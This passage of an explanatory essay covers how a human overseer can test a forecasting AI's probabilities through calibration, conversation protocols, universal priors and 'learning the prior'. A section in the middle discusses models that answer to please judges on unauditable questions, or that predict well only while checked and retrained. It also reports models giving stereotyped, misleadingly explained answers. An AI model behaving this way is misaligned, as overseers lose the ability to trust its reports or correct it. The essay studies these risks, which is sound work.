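The last two rows show that the data determine which forecaster moves. When half the trials succeed, only the forecaster who started at 10% moves. The gap after n trials is 4 ÷ (n + 10), so it takes 70 trials to shrink to five points. When a tenth succeed, only the forecaster who started at 50% moves. That forecaster's prior counts for 40 imaginary trials, compared with 10 for the other's, so the gap is 16 ÷ (n + 40) and takes 280 trials to shrink to five points. Without any trials, Bayes' rule leaves the gap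 at 40 points.

The disagreement also persists if the priors break the condition. In one of QuantEcon's examples, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Neither ever updates, so they remain 45 percentage points apart however many tosses they watch.

The theorem is about agreement, and two agents who agree can share a mistaken assumption. QuantEcon mentions a Bayesian who believes that all the data come from one of two sources, when in fact each observation comes from a mixture of both. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a certain kind of drug runs short in either 10% or 60% of winters, and the true figure is 35%. Over time, the forecaster becomes nearly certain of 60%, because 60% fits the data better than 10% does, and keeps forecasting it. More Bayesian updating would not correct this error, but the manager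 could correct it by counting outcomes. She would see that about 35% of the "60%" winters ended in shortages, and she would read 60% as 35% from then on, without ever finding out which assumption was wrong.

The agreement that Blackwell and Dubins proved covers every event in the whole future, not just the next trial, and it takes much longer to reach. In a QuantEcon simulation, two agents start out giving heads probabilities of 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, they are only about one percentage point apart on the next toss. But they are still 23 points apart on some events in the distant future, such as whether the long-run share of heads falls in a certain range.

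Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover that coin, because an agent who spreads probability smoothly over all possible rates assigns zero probability to any exact rate, such as 65%. *Compatible Measures and Merging* fills part of this gap by showing that predictions about the near future come together at almost all times under a weaker condition, which holds, for instance, if one agent's probabilities are spread around the other's. That would be enough for a manager who only wants to know about next winter.

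### What a calibration record says about merging

People can see a model's calibration record but not the true probabilities, so they can't check directly whether the model's probabilities have merged with the true ones. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, proved that, for the right pairs of definitions of merging and calibration, forecasts merge with the true probabilities exactly when they are calibrated.

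The right kind of calibration is far more demanding than the everyday kind and uses checking rules. *Any Inspection Is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) defines these rules in a general form. A checking rule determines, from the history so far, whether to check the next forecast and for which event. The forecaster passes if the average forecast matches the observed frequency over all the occasions checked. In the long run, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes any such rule with probability 1.

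Dawid gives an example of why one rule isn't enough. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but in spells, so that 80% of wet days are followed by another wet day. A forecaster who assumes the days are independent will settle on 50% every day and look perfectly calibrated. An inspector who checks only the days after rain will find that it rained on 80% of them, although the forecasts gave 50%. The manager could likewise check the model separately on winters that follow a shortage, or on drugs with a single supplier.

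Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in *Calibration* that a forecaster who passed every conceivable rule would have merged with the truth, but that passing every rule a computer could run does not guarantee this. Calibration guarantees only that the forecasts will, at some distant date, look consistent with past outcomes, whereas merging guarantees that they will be consistent with future ones. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore still pass as calibrated. An overseer with a spreadsheet will apply perhaps a dozen rules, so a record that passes them all does not show that the forecaster has merged with the truth.

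### Conversation calibration

Merging needs both parties to see the same evidence, and Aumann's theorem needs them to share a prior. The manager and the model do neither. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) deals with this situation. Its example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from many more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

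In their protocol, a new case arrives each day. The model gives a forecast, the human replies with hers, the model revises its forecast, and so on until the two are within ε of each other. Then both learn the outcome, and the next day begins. The model is *conversation-calibrated* if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

the sum of (v − outcome) = 0,

where the sum runs over all the days on which the model gave v in round k just after the human had given v′. In other words, its 60% forecasts must come true 60% of the time among the days when she had just answered 10%, and also among the days when she had just answered 50%. The condition for the human is the same with the roles reversed.

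If both satisfy it, then over a long enough series of days they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most

1/(ε²δ)

rounds. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds, to agree within ten points on 90% of days. It is the same bound that Aaronson proved for two Bayesians with a common prior.

The proof needs only a little algebra. On the days when the model gave v and the human then replied v′, the average outcome is v′, because she is calibrated on exactly this group of days. The model's average squared error on those days is therefore higher than hers by (v − v′)². The same holds for the model's next reply to her. The rest follows Aaronson's proof. Each round in which the two are more than ε apart on at least a fraction δ of all days lowers the average squared error by more than δε², so there must be fewer than 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. Longer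 conversations also end in more accurate forecasts, since each of these rounds improves accuracy.

This argument uses no prior. The days don't have to come from a stable process, and an opponent could even choose them to be as difficult as possible. Aaronson's proof used the prior to establish that each speaker's estimate was right on average given what the other had just said, and here the record of outcomes establishes that directly. Roth explains the reasoning in the lecture slides *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*. True probabilities would be right on average for any selection of cases, but nobody can measure them for a one-off event, such as Canada becoming the 51st state before July. A particular task may need only a few of their properties, and agreement needs only that each estimate be right on average given what the other speaker just said. A Bayesian with a correct prior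 meets this condition automatically, so Aaronson's theorem becomes a special case.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The manager has to meet the condition too, but no such algorithm exists for her, and people who are stubborn or easily swayed may not meet it. She also won't exchange a thousand messages about one antibiotic. However, the bound is a worst case, and it drops to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the same settings, if the two exchange only recommended actions and ε measures how much either expects to lose by following the other's recommendation.

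### Sorting past cases by both forecasts

The manager can use the main idea without any protocol. Suppose she has a log of 340 drugs from past winters, with her forecast and the model's for each. For simplicity, every forecast is either 10% or 60%.

| Manager's forecast | Model's forecast | Drugs | Ran short | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 10% | 60% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
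| 60% | 10% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Taken separately, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The manager gave 240 drugs a 10% chance of running short, and 24 did. She gave another 100 drugs a 60% chance, and 60 did. The model's totals are the same, and both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.134. Both would pass an ordinary calibration check, so it would not help her choose between their forecasts for the antibiotic, which are 10% from her and 60% from the model.

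The second row does help, because 18 of the 40 earlier drugs on which they disagreed in just this way ran short, so she should forecast about 45%. That is much closer to the model's number than to hers, and she can reach it without any theory about whose prior was better. If she used the last column for every drug, the Brier score on this log would fall from 0.134 to 0.112. She would also meet her half of the conversation-calibration condition for her first reply, because her forecasts would be right on average whichever number the model had opened with.

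With only forty cases, the outcomes fit true rates from roughly 30% to 60%. That range rules out her 10% but only just casts doubt on the model's 60%. People with different priors would also still read the row slightly differently. Someone who started with Beta(1,9) would conclude 38%, and someone who started with Beta(20,20) would conclude 47.5%. The outcomes have reduced a 40-point difference to under ten points, which may or may not be enough to settle what she orders.

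Recent work with language models uses a learned version of this table. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different views of the same maze and let them exchange short messages before choosing a move. In some runs the agents sent only the move they favoured, and in others they sent probabilities for each move. In theory probabilities should work better, because a recommended move alone doesn't show how confident the agent is. In a three-round puzzle that the researchers analysed mathematically, agents who exchanged only actions made the wrong final choice a quarter of the time, while agents who exchanged exact probabilities pooled everything they knew.

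When the agents were pretrained language models, however, the probabilities they stated were often no more useful than bare recommendations. Earlier studies had found that models tend to state too much or too little confidence, and that they drift toward whatever the other party has just said. Shi and colleagues therefore used past cases to learn a correction that takes the current message and the one before it and returns how often each move was right. The correction consistently improved the decisions of all the models they tested. They also proved, for their puzzle, that such a correction can recover the undistorted probability as long as the distortion never maps two different beliefs to the same message. These results are good evidence for the manager's table, because the correction worked on forecasters with unknown priors and known biases. However, they come from mazes, where right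 answers are plentiful and easy to get.

Even perfect conversation calibration can leave knowledge unused. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the manager sees one fair coin flip, the model sees another, and the drug runs short exactly when the two differ. Neither flip alone helps predict a shortage, so both forecasters say 50%, agree at once and are perfectly calibrated. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the drug would run short.

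The 2025 paper shows that, under two conditions, exchanging forecasts makes the final forecasts about as accurate as the best rule that uses both parties' information, again without assuming that a prior exists. First, within every group of cases with the same latest pair of forecasts, each party must forecast as well as the best rule in some family that uses only that party's own information. Second, whenever a rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. The coin example fails the second condition.

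Another way to deal with the missing shared prior is to build one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the common prior assumption because an AI system can't be expected to start with the same prior as every person on every task. It measures the distance between the two priors and proves that, with high probability, the parties can find a common one however far apart they began. Finding a common prior would restore the conditions for agreement, but it would not by itself make that prior a good one. Someone would still have to look at outcomes for that.

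### What the record must contain

All of these results require many resolved cases. If the manager and the model both round to the nearest ten points, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of forecasts. Forty cases for each pair would take 4,840 cases, and every further round of conversation needs its own table. She could use broader groups, such as "low" and "high", but then the row for her antibiotic would also contain drugs that the two of them barely disagreed about. The cases also have to be comparable. Forty disagreements about cancer drugs may be a poor guide to an antibiotic, and she can't determine from the arithmetic whether they are.

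Both parties also have to observe the outcomes. In the conversation protocol, they learn what happened at the end of each day. Without that step, neither the algorithm nor the manager can tell whether a group of forecasts is right on average, and each keeps the estimate its prior gave, as in the first row of the Beta table.

Finally, the table is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. It assumes that the next drug in the second row is like the 40 before it. A new pandemic could make that false overnight, and the log would still show 45%. The protocol doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. But the guarantee covers only the average over a long series of days. The algorithm meets it by correcting errors after they appear, so in the first winter of a pandemic it would be learning from the hospital's own shortages.

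## The case that a different prior defeats the check

The manager's table works as long as the next drug resembles the forty before it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a case where new questions may not resemble the old ones. Suppose someone has a large set of forecasting questions from the last few years, with their answers, and wants forecasts for the coming years. The usual method is to fit a neural network to the old questions and then use it to answer the new ones. But many functions fit the old answers equally well, and the network's implicit prior determines which one training produces. Engineers chose the architecture and training method behind that prior because they produce good fits quickly, and the resulting forecasts may be very different from what a sensible person would conclude from the same data.

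People who hold this view can accept that the model is calibrated on every question that has resolved. They argue that functions which give the same answers to all those questions may give different answers to the others, and that overseers can't tell from the score which function the model has learned.

### Huskies on snow

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Suppose a network learns breeds from labelled pictures in which every husky, and no other dog, stands on snow. The network could learn that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves, or that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules label every training picture correctly, but they give different labels to a husky on grass.

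Bayes' rule shows why more pictures of the same kind don't help. Each photograph multiplies the odds between the two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to its label. Both gave the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same even after a million photographs. Say the network behaves as if the snow rule were fifty times as likely as the other, while a person thinks the snow rule is a thousand times less likely than the other. For a husky on grass, the network will put the chance of a husky at about 2% and the person at 99.9%. Both would still get perfect scores on new pictures from the original collection.

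Merging can't close this gap, because none of the evidence the two share bears on their disagreement. A single labelled picture of a husky on grass would nearly close it, so the argument holds only where nobody can get equivalent evidence.

In the manager's records, the drugs that come from only one or two factories might also be the drugs that newspapers write about, and a model could have learned to predict shortages from either pattern. For forecasts of the next winter's shortages, she can find out which it learned by tracking single-factory drugs that no newspaper mentions over a few winters. She has no such test if she asks whether a new buying policy will leave the region with fewer suppliers in 2045, and the model's answer may depend entirely on which pattern its training happened to favour.

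The husky example is an illustration, not an experiment. Barnes says only that a network's prior probably doesn't favour the sensible rule. A current image model would very likely recognise the husky, but its training data already include dogs on all kinds of ground, including grass.

### What a universal prior guarantees

An obvious response is to give the model a prior so broad that enough data can always correct it. The best-known candidate comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. In his prior, the probability of a data sequence is roughly the chance that a computer running random bits as its program will produce output that begins with that sequence. Random bits are more likely to form a short program than a long one, so sequences with short descriptions get more probability.

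Priors of this kind are *universal*. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c greater than zero such that

P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every sequence x.

The guarantee is easiest to read with a logarithmic score, which charges a forecaster −log₂(p) bits when the event that happened had been given probability p. A forecast of 50% costs one bit whatever happens, and giving 1% to something that then happens costs 6.64 bits. Over a series of predictions the charges add up to −log₂ P(x), so taking logarithms of the inequality gives

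total cost of P ≤ total cost of Q + log₂(1/c).

P's total log loss exceeds Q's by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the series runs, even if Q is the best computable forecaster. The probabilities that any two Solomonoff priors assign to the same series also differ by at most a constant factor.

Christiano accepts this guarantee but thinks it is much less helpful when data are finite. Suppose c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound 100 bits. Spread over a million questions, that is a ten-thousandth of a bit each, far too little for a calibration check to detect. But the loss can also be concentrated in a few questions. A model that gives 99% to a false claim loses 6.64 bits relative to a forecaster who was sure of the truth, and fifteen such claims add up to 99.7 bits. The model can therefore be confidently wrong about fifteen claims and right about everything else without violating the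 guarantee, and all fifteen may be claims that nobody can check. A constant of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is also rather generous, since it corresponds to about a hundred bits of extra program, or twelve characters of text.

The limit of fifteen depends on the forecaster learning each answer before making the next prediction. Suppose a forecaster has two theories that fit the past equally well and puts 99% on the wrong one. The forecaster then judges a thousand claims that are all true under the wrong theory and false under the right one. Learning the first answer makes the forecaster drop the wrong theory, so the total loss is 6.64 bits. Without any answers, the forecaster gives 99% to all thousand false claims and still doesn't violate the guarantee. Dawid's theorem depends on feedback in the same way.

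Nor could the manager and the model agree to use "the" universal prior, because there are infinitely many, each depending on a choice of programming language. After a long run of zeros, a prior built on an ordinary language predicts another zero, but a prior built on a contrived enough language predicts a one. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) disputes the claim that Solomonoff prediction, which uses such a prior, justifies preferring simple theories. It argues that what the method calls simplicity is better understood as one particular assumption about the world. No computer can calculate these priors exactly, and computable approximations to two of them need not converge with each other.

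### Predictors that behave well while someone is checking

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. Christiano also worries that training may favour a model whose answers are good only where people can check them. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of his proposals, sets out the argument by comparing a policy of answering each question as accurately as possible with a policy of giving whatever answer would look best to the people judging it.

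Suppose the manager asks how much of the antibiotic its manufacturer has in stock, a figure that nobody outside the company will ever audit. A model with the accurate policy would give its best estimate from what it has learned about factories and shipments, while a model with the other policy would give the figure she is most likely to believe. If she asks whether the drug will be on her shelf in January, both models would give the same answer because she will see whether it is there, so their records on resolved questions would be identical.

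Christiano suspects that the second policy may be simpler, and so easier for training to find. A model that predicts people well already has most of what it needs to work out which answer will please them. Reporting the state of a warehouse also requires a way to turn whatever the network has stored about warehouses into honest sentences. But he has also pointed out that a capable model with the second policy would first work out what is true and then decide what to say, and just reporting the truth would take less computation. Which effect is stronger in a real network is an empirical question that the argument doesn't answer.

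In a more alarming version, a system with almost any long-term aim would have reason to predict well while people score and retrain it, since bad predictions would get it modified. It would lose that reason once its predictions could no longer be checked. Every case in the training data includes a check, and compiling a track record requires one too, so neither can show how the system behaves without a check.

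Christiano called these problems huge obstructions in theory but thought it unclear how serious they were in practice. Much of the debate has concerned Solomonoff's prior, the purest case. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs in that prior simulate whole universes, some of which will contain agents with preferences. If those agents worked out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they could arrange events to change the predictions in their favour.

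In the exchange published as *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objected that the agents couldn't know how to influence the program's output. A program's output rules have no effect on what happens inside the simulated world, so its inhabitants can't discover them by experiment. In the critic's example there are 80 instructions with three equally likely settings each, or about 10³⁸ possible sets of rules, and the inhabitants can only guess. Christiano replied that they could ignore the rules they couldn't influence and send the same message through many of the others at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter. He argued that a rule that reads such a signal should be simpler than one that reads a particular camera on Earth. He accepted the critic's mathematical point about guessing but didn't see how it contradicted his account.

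*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reports that its author now takes the argument more seriously than before, though with many reservations. The author changed position because Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to the fact that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, which might make it exploitable. A commenter on the essay remains unconvinced and adds that any real machine could only approximate Solomonoff induction, so the argument may or may not apply to real machines.

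The case loses little if an overseer disregards the simulated universes. The two-policies argument assumes only that people train a model on questions they can check and then use it on questions they can't, which is already common practice. It shows that a model with a good record on the first kind of question could still give bad answers to the second, but not that it is likely to.

### What agreement costs when no outcome arrives

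If no outcome will be available, the manager and the model can still talk. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* examines how long such a conversation must last when the parties have no common prior. It measures the distance between two priors as the smallest total change that would make them the same. The manager's prior of about 4% and the model's of 33% are roughly 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 2.

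For two parties and one question, the theorem puts the number of messages needed to come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, at no more than some constant times

D + 1/(εδ)².

The second term comes from Aaronson's work on people who do share a prior. D is the price of not sharing one. It is the number of distinct states of the world that the answer might depend on. (With N parties and M questions, the bound grows to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).)

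The number of states matters because of how the procedure finds a common prior. The parties take turns announcing their estimates, and each uses what it hears to rule out states. After every round, the procedure tests whether any single prior could explain all their current beliefs. If one could, they adopt it and continue as Aaronson's agents would. If not, they keep announcing estimates. A party that starts with D states can split them into finer groups at most D − 1 times, which limits how long this stage can last.

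D doubles with each yes-or-no fact the answer depends on. Ten facts, such as whether each of ten factories is running, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and thirty give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At one message a second, and ignoring the unknown constant, the first stage would take 17 minutes for ten facts and 34 years for thirty. For ε = δ = 0.1, the second stage adds 10,000 messages, or a little under three hours, regardless of the number of facts.

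These figures are upper bounds, and a quicker method might exist. For two parties and one question, the lower bound that Nayebi proves for every possible method is proportional to log(1/ε) and doesn't include D. Nayebi proves a lower bound that grows with D for only one class of conversations, in which each bit of a message shifts the likelihoods by a limited factor and the parties build a common prior from a particular set of equations. The bounds therefore don't show that every conversation about thirty facts must be impractically long.

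The first stage of the proof also seems to have a difficulty. It assumes that, as long as the parties disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and rule out a state. That is true of people with a common prior, but it can fail when priors differ. Suppose the manager and the model have exactly the same evidence, each knows the other's prior, and the evidence leaves a shortage possible but not certain. Each could have predicted the other's number, so hearing it rules out nothing. They will go on saying 10% and 60%, as Lipman's owner and buyer would if their priors openly differed. The result makes most sense where the parties' pooled private information nearly settles the question, which it doesn't in the antibiotic case.

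Real agents also have limited computing power, and the computation described in the paper is far beyond them. With two agents, one question and very loose standards for agreement, the bound on the number of basic operations is around 10 to the power of 10¹³. The agents in that example share a prior, however, so the bound reflects the computation needed to imitate perfect Bayesians, and the manager can't use it to judge the harm that a different prior does.

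The comparison with conversation calibration is more useful to her. Collina and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because predictions are checked against daily outcomes. Without those outcomes, the only general guarantee is a bound that may grow with the number of relevant states of the world.

Nayebi describes the main setting as a best case because the agents are perfectly rational and every message arrives intact. He argues that if agreement is hard there, it can only be harder in practice. He is still cautiously optimistic, provided that people limit their objectives and exploit the task's structure. Agreement on full expectations isn't always necessary, since people may only need to agree on what to do. In a plain-language summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he says that D is often exponentially large in practice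 and recommends shrinking it by concentrating on the cases where an error would be dangerous. For the manager, that might mean asking only whether either of two critical factories will close. A commenter on the summary thinks the natural next question is when people can make D small in practice.

### Learning the prior

Christiano's own remedy is to give the system a better prior from the start. He called this scheme "learning the prior", and Barnes calls it "imitative generalisation".

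- Z is a body of background material that a person can read. For drug shortages, it might be a few pages on how often drugs run short, what happens when a factory closes, and how far to trust news reports.
- Prior(Z) is the probability a person would give to that material before seeing the data.
- f(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would give to the answer y to question x, taking everything in Z as true. A network learns to imitate these judgements.

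The system then searches for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over all the past cases (x, y).

The first term rewards background material that people find plausible, and the second rewards material that would have helped them predict what happened. In the husky example, one version of Z describes a wolf-like dog and another describes white pixels. Both would lead a person to label every training picture correctly, so the second term is the same for each. If people find the first description a thousand times more plausible, it scores about 10 bits higher. The pixel description would still come out ahead if it gave the labels of eleven pictures twice the probability that the dog description did.

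People then use the winning Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate those answers and supplies the rest. People now judge how to generalise from the old questions to the new ones, which is the step where the strange prior caused errors. The network only has to answer more questions of the kind it was trained on.

The human judges consider one question at a time, with Z in front of them, so no person has to read all the data. Barnes suggests showing them two versions of Z and asking which is more likely, then training a model on many such comparisons. This way, the judges don't have to put a number on the plausibility of several pages of text. In effect, the scheme applies a belief-based check to the model's assumptions and an outcome-based check to how well those assumptions fit the past.

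This is an attractive division of labour, but it depends on people being able to read Z. A large network may have learned things that can't be put into words. Barnes doubts that people could follow written instructions about how proteins fold, and even a full description of what a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. If people leave that knowledge out, the scheme will predict less well than an ordinary network, and few developers will want it. One alternative is to let Z be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this unit responds to dogs' ears". People would then have to judge whether the notes were true, and a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the training pictures well. Christiano later came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. The scheme would then resemble interpretability research, the attempt to work out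 what a trained network has learned by examining its insides.

Long versions of Z also make Prior(Z) very hard to judge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers a Z made up of many statements, so its prior is the probability that all of them are true. If there are a thousand statements, each 99% likely and independent of the rest, that probability is about 1 in 23,000. If the statements are either all true or all false, it is 99%. A person who can keep only a few statements in mind at once has to work out which case is closer to the truth.

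Checking the statements in pairs is not enough. Suppose the three statements about a roll of a fair four-sided die are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true together equally often. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. Someone who wanted to make an impossible Z look plausible could therefore truthfully cite the probability of every pair.

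Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, showed why sorting the statements into separate topics may not work either. If a model generates the statements, a chain of closely related sentences can lead from huskies to ripe tomatoes, even though the first and last sentences are unrelated. The chain has no natural place to cut, and there is no small number of related statements at which a judge could safely stop.

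The scheme may also leave the more alarming worry unresolved. A network that imitates human answers could still have aims of its own, and it might notice when training has ended. Even without such aims, training can miss rare failures. A network that gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, on average, has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training questions without one. It has about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000.

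The approach also assumes that the human prior is the better one. That is easy to accept for dogs, which people have seen all their lives. But for a supply chain that no overseer has studied, or for the world in 2045, people may find a false Z more plausible than a true one. The scheme would then build their mistake into the model.

No one seems to have published a trial of the full scheme. Barnes described it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In a podcast interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said its proponents didn't have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". People were still discussing it on alignment forums in June 2026.

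Researchers have built some of the pieces for other purposes. *Language and Experience* describes agents that learn new tasks by Bayesian inference over explicit models of the world, which they write as programs. A language model supplies the probability that a person with given beliefs would offer a given piece of advice, so the agents can treat human advice as evidence. The website Deep Paper summarises a more relevant system, which states its hypotheses in ordinary language and has a prior that researchers tune to match human judgements. It closely reproduced human ratings (R² of about 0.95) on a task where people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them, and it considered only 100 hypotheses. It did worse when it had to state them in code. So a machine can learn something like a human prior for a small problem with a readable Z. But the test measured agreement with people's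 ratings, and people could treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy only if they knew their own prior was sound.

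## What the overseer's own beliefs can show

If people and language models usually started from nearly the same priors, the manager could treat a gap as wide as that between 10% and 60% as a sign that something had gone wrong. Researchers have measured some of these priors, and how close they are depends a good deal on the subject.

### How far people's and models' beliefs differ

Psychologists used chains of questions to elicit people's priors years before anyone tried the method on a language model. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths could therefore test GPT-4 on problems that already had human results. GPT-4 estimated how strongly one thing causes another, how often a coin lands heads, and six everyday quantities, such as film earnings and cake baking times. Each chain had 12 steps.

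For all six quantities, GPT-4's most common answers were close to people's. They differed most clearly on how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic, so an overseer who marked it down for disagreeing with her about pharaohs would have penalized the better forecaster. The comparison is rough, though, because the human results were available only as published graphs, so the researchers had to compare the shapes by eye.

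They also asked GPT-4 about the future. Its median date for superhuman AI was 2042, while experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of it by 2047. GPT-4 had probably been trained on much of what experts have written on the subject, so its rough agreement with them adds little evidence beyond the survey.

The coin result now looks doubtful. GPT-4's chains mostly ended at coins that always land heads or always land tails, which seems a strange belief about coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no prior could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model is given 7 heads in 10 flips and predicts 70 in 100. The next step simulates ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads and gives the model the new count. The count changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10 and then stays there, because a model given 10 heads in 10 predicts 100 in 100.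 The expected count stays the same from one step to the next, so 70% of the chains that start at 7 heads end at "always heads" and 30% at "always tails".

If the chains were revealing a real prior, they would end in the same place wherever they began. Cui and Yu tested this by varying the starting count. GPT-4o mini's results depended on where the chains started, much as the no-prior account predicts. Two Claude models settled around 50% from every start, and a Llama model settled on low numbers. For questions about how long a man would live, each model's chains reached a similar distribution from every start, so the method does seem to find a prior on that subject.

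Researchers can also ask people and models for their beliefs directly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked 348 people and two language models how likely it was that the man in a scenario was the pilot. People's average answer was about 77%, GPT-4o's was 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 93%. The difference between 77% and 93% is larger than it looks, because the odds are about 3.4 to 1 for people and 13.8 to 1 for Claude. If a clue were ten times as likely when the man is not the pilot, someone who started at the human average should drop to about 25% and conclude that he probably isn't the pilot, while someone who started at Claude's average should drop only to 58% and still think he probably is.

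But people also disagreed with each other. Their answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points, roughly the gap between the average person and Claude, so an overseer could easily differ as much from a colleague. Claude's own answers had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so she would learn little more from asking it a hundred times than from asking it once.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) ran the widest study of this kind, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, using 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. They had at least 25 people rate each inference from 0 to 100, and sampled 30 ratings from each of eight reasoning models. People and models mostly agreed about what was very likely or very unlikely, but diverged in between, where people often gave middling ratings and the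 models seldom did. Noise in the human data doesn't explain the difference, because a fresh group of people gave almost the same average ratings for a sample of the inferences (a correlation of 0.98). Giving the models more room to reason didn't significantly change their median rating on any inference in that sample.

People and models usually agree when something is nearly certain or nearly impossible. They often differ in the middle of the scale, so a difference there is weak evidence of a fault. The study can't show whether people or models gave the better numbers, because the inferences have no recorded outcomes.

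All these comparisons use answers a model gives when asked, but its choices might follow a different estimate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for this. Suppose the model gives several drugs a 60% chance of running short but recommends stocking up on only some of them. If those drugs run short more often than the others, the model's choices contain information that its 60% left out, so 60% can't be the belief behind them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the stated number is usually a good guide for strong models. The researchers inferred each model's underlying belief from many different answers. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak ones.

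### The same answer for different reasons

Two forecasters can also give the same number while picturing the subject differently. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls a difference in judgements *divergence* and a difference in how two people or systems represent the subject *misalignment*. Its main example is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. Galileo put the sun at the centre of the universe and Urban put the earth there, yet the astronomical models of the time made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear. Anyone who compared their eclipse predictions would have concluded that the two men agreed.

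Divergence is easy to measure because one question gives the gap between two probabilities, but measuring misalignment takes many questions. A common method is to ask each party how similar various pairs of things are and then compare the two patterns of answers. The manager might find that she groups drugs by the number of factories that make them, while the model groups them by how often newspapers write about them. She and the model could still give the same forecast for most drugs.

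Misalignment can also make evidence push two forecasters further apart, even when both apply Bayes' rule correctly. In the example of the manufacturer's letter, the manager and the model agreed that a letter triples the odds of a shortage, and they differed only in their starting probabilities. Suppose instead that both start at 50% and the manager still triples the odds after a letter, but the model has learned that companies that send warnings usually fix the problem, so it divides the odds by three. After one letter, the manager is at 75% and the model at 25%. After a second, independent letter, they are at 90% and 10%.

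Other evidence, like the photographs of huskies on snow, changes neither side's beliefs. Similarly, both theories of the universe predicted that stars would look the same size all year, so only other observations, such as the phases of Venus, could distinguish between them.

Oktar and colleagues worry that current training methods reduce divergence without reducing misalignment. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which brings the answers closer to people's judgements. In one experiment they cite, language models read ambiguous stories about a crime with two suspects. When the experimenters swapped the suspects' race and gender, the models consistently picked whichever suspect belonged to the stereotyped group and explained the choice with irrelevant details, although the same models would denounce racism if asked about it.

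### Scoring a forecast by the overseer's beliefs

Suppose the manager decides not to wait for winter and scores the model by what she believes now. She thinks the chance of a shortage is q, and the model has answered p. By her own probabilities, the model's expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's answer affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. The overseer will therefore expect the best score from a forecaster who repeats her own probability, whatever it is. The same algebra makes the Brier score reward honesty when forecasts are scored against outcomes, but here it rewards copying because they are scored against the overseer's beliefs.

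| Forecast | Expected score if the chance is 10%, as the manager believes | Expected score if the chance is really 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The model's 60% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| A compromise of 35% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A copy of the manager's 10% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns. The model's forecast of 60% has a better expected score than 10% whenever the true chance is above 35%, so it can be the better forecast without being exactly right.

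She could avoid part of the error by updating her belief on the model's answer before she scores it. From her log of joint forecasts, she can estimate a 45% chance for drugs like this one. At 45%, she should expect the model's forecast to score 0.27 and her own original 10% to score 0.37. But the log is a record of outcomes, so the check no longer relies only on her beliefs.

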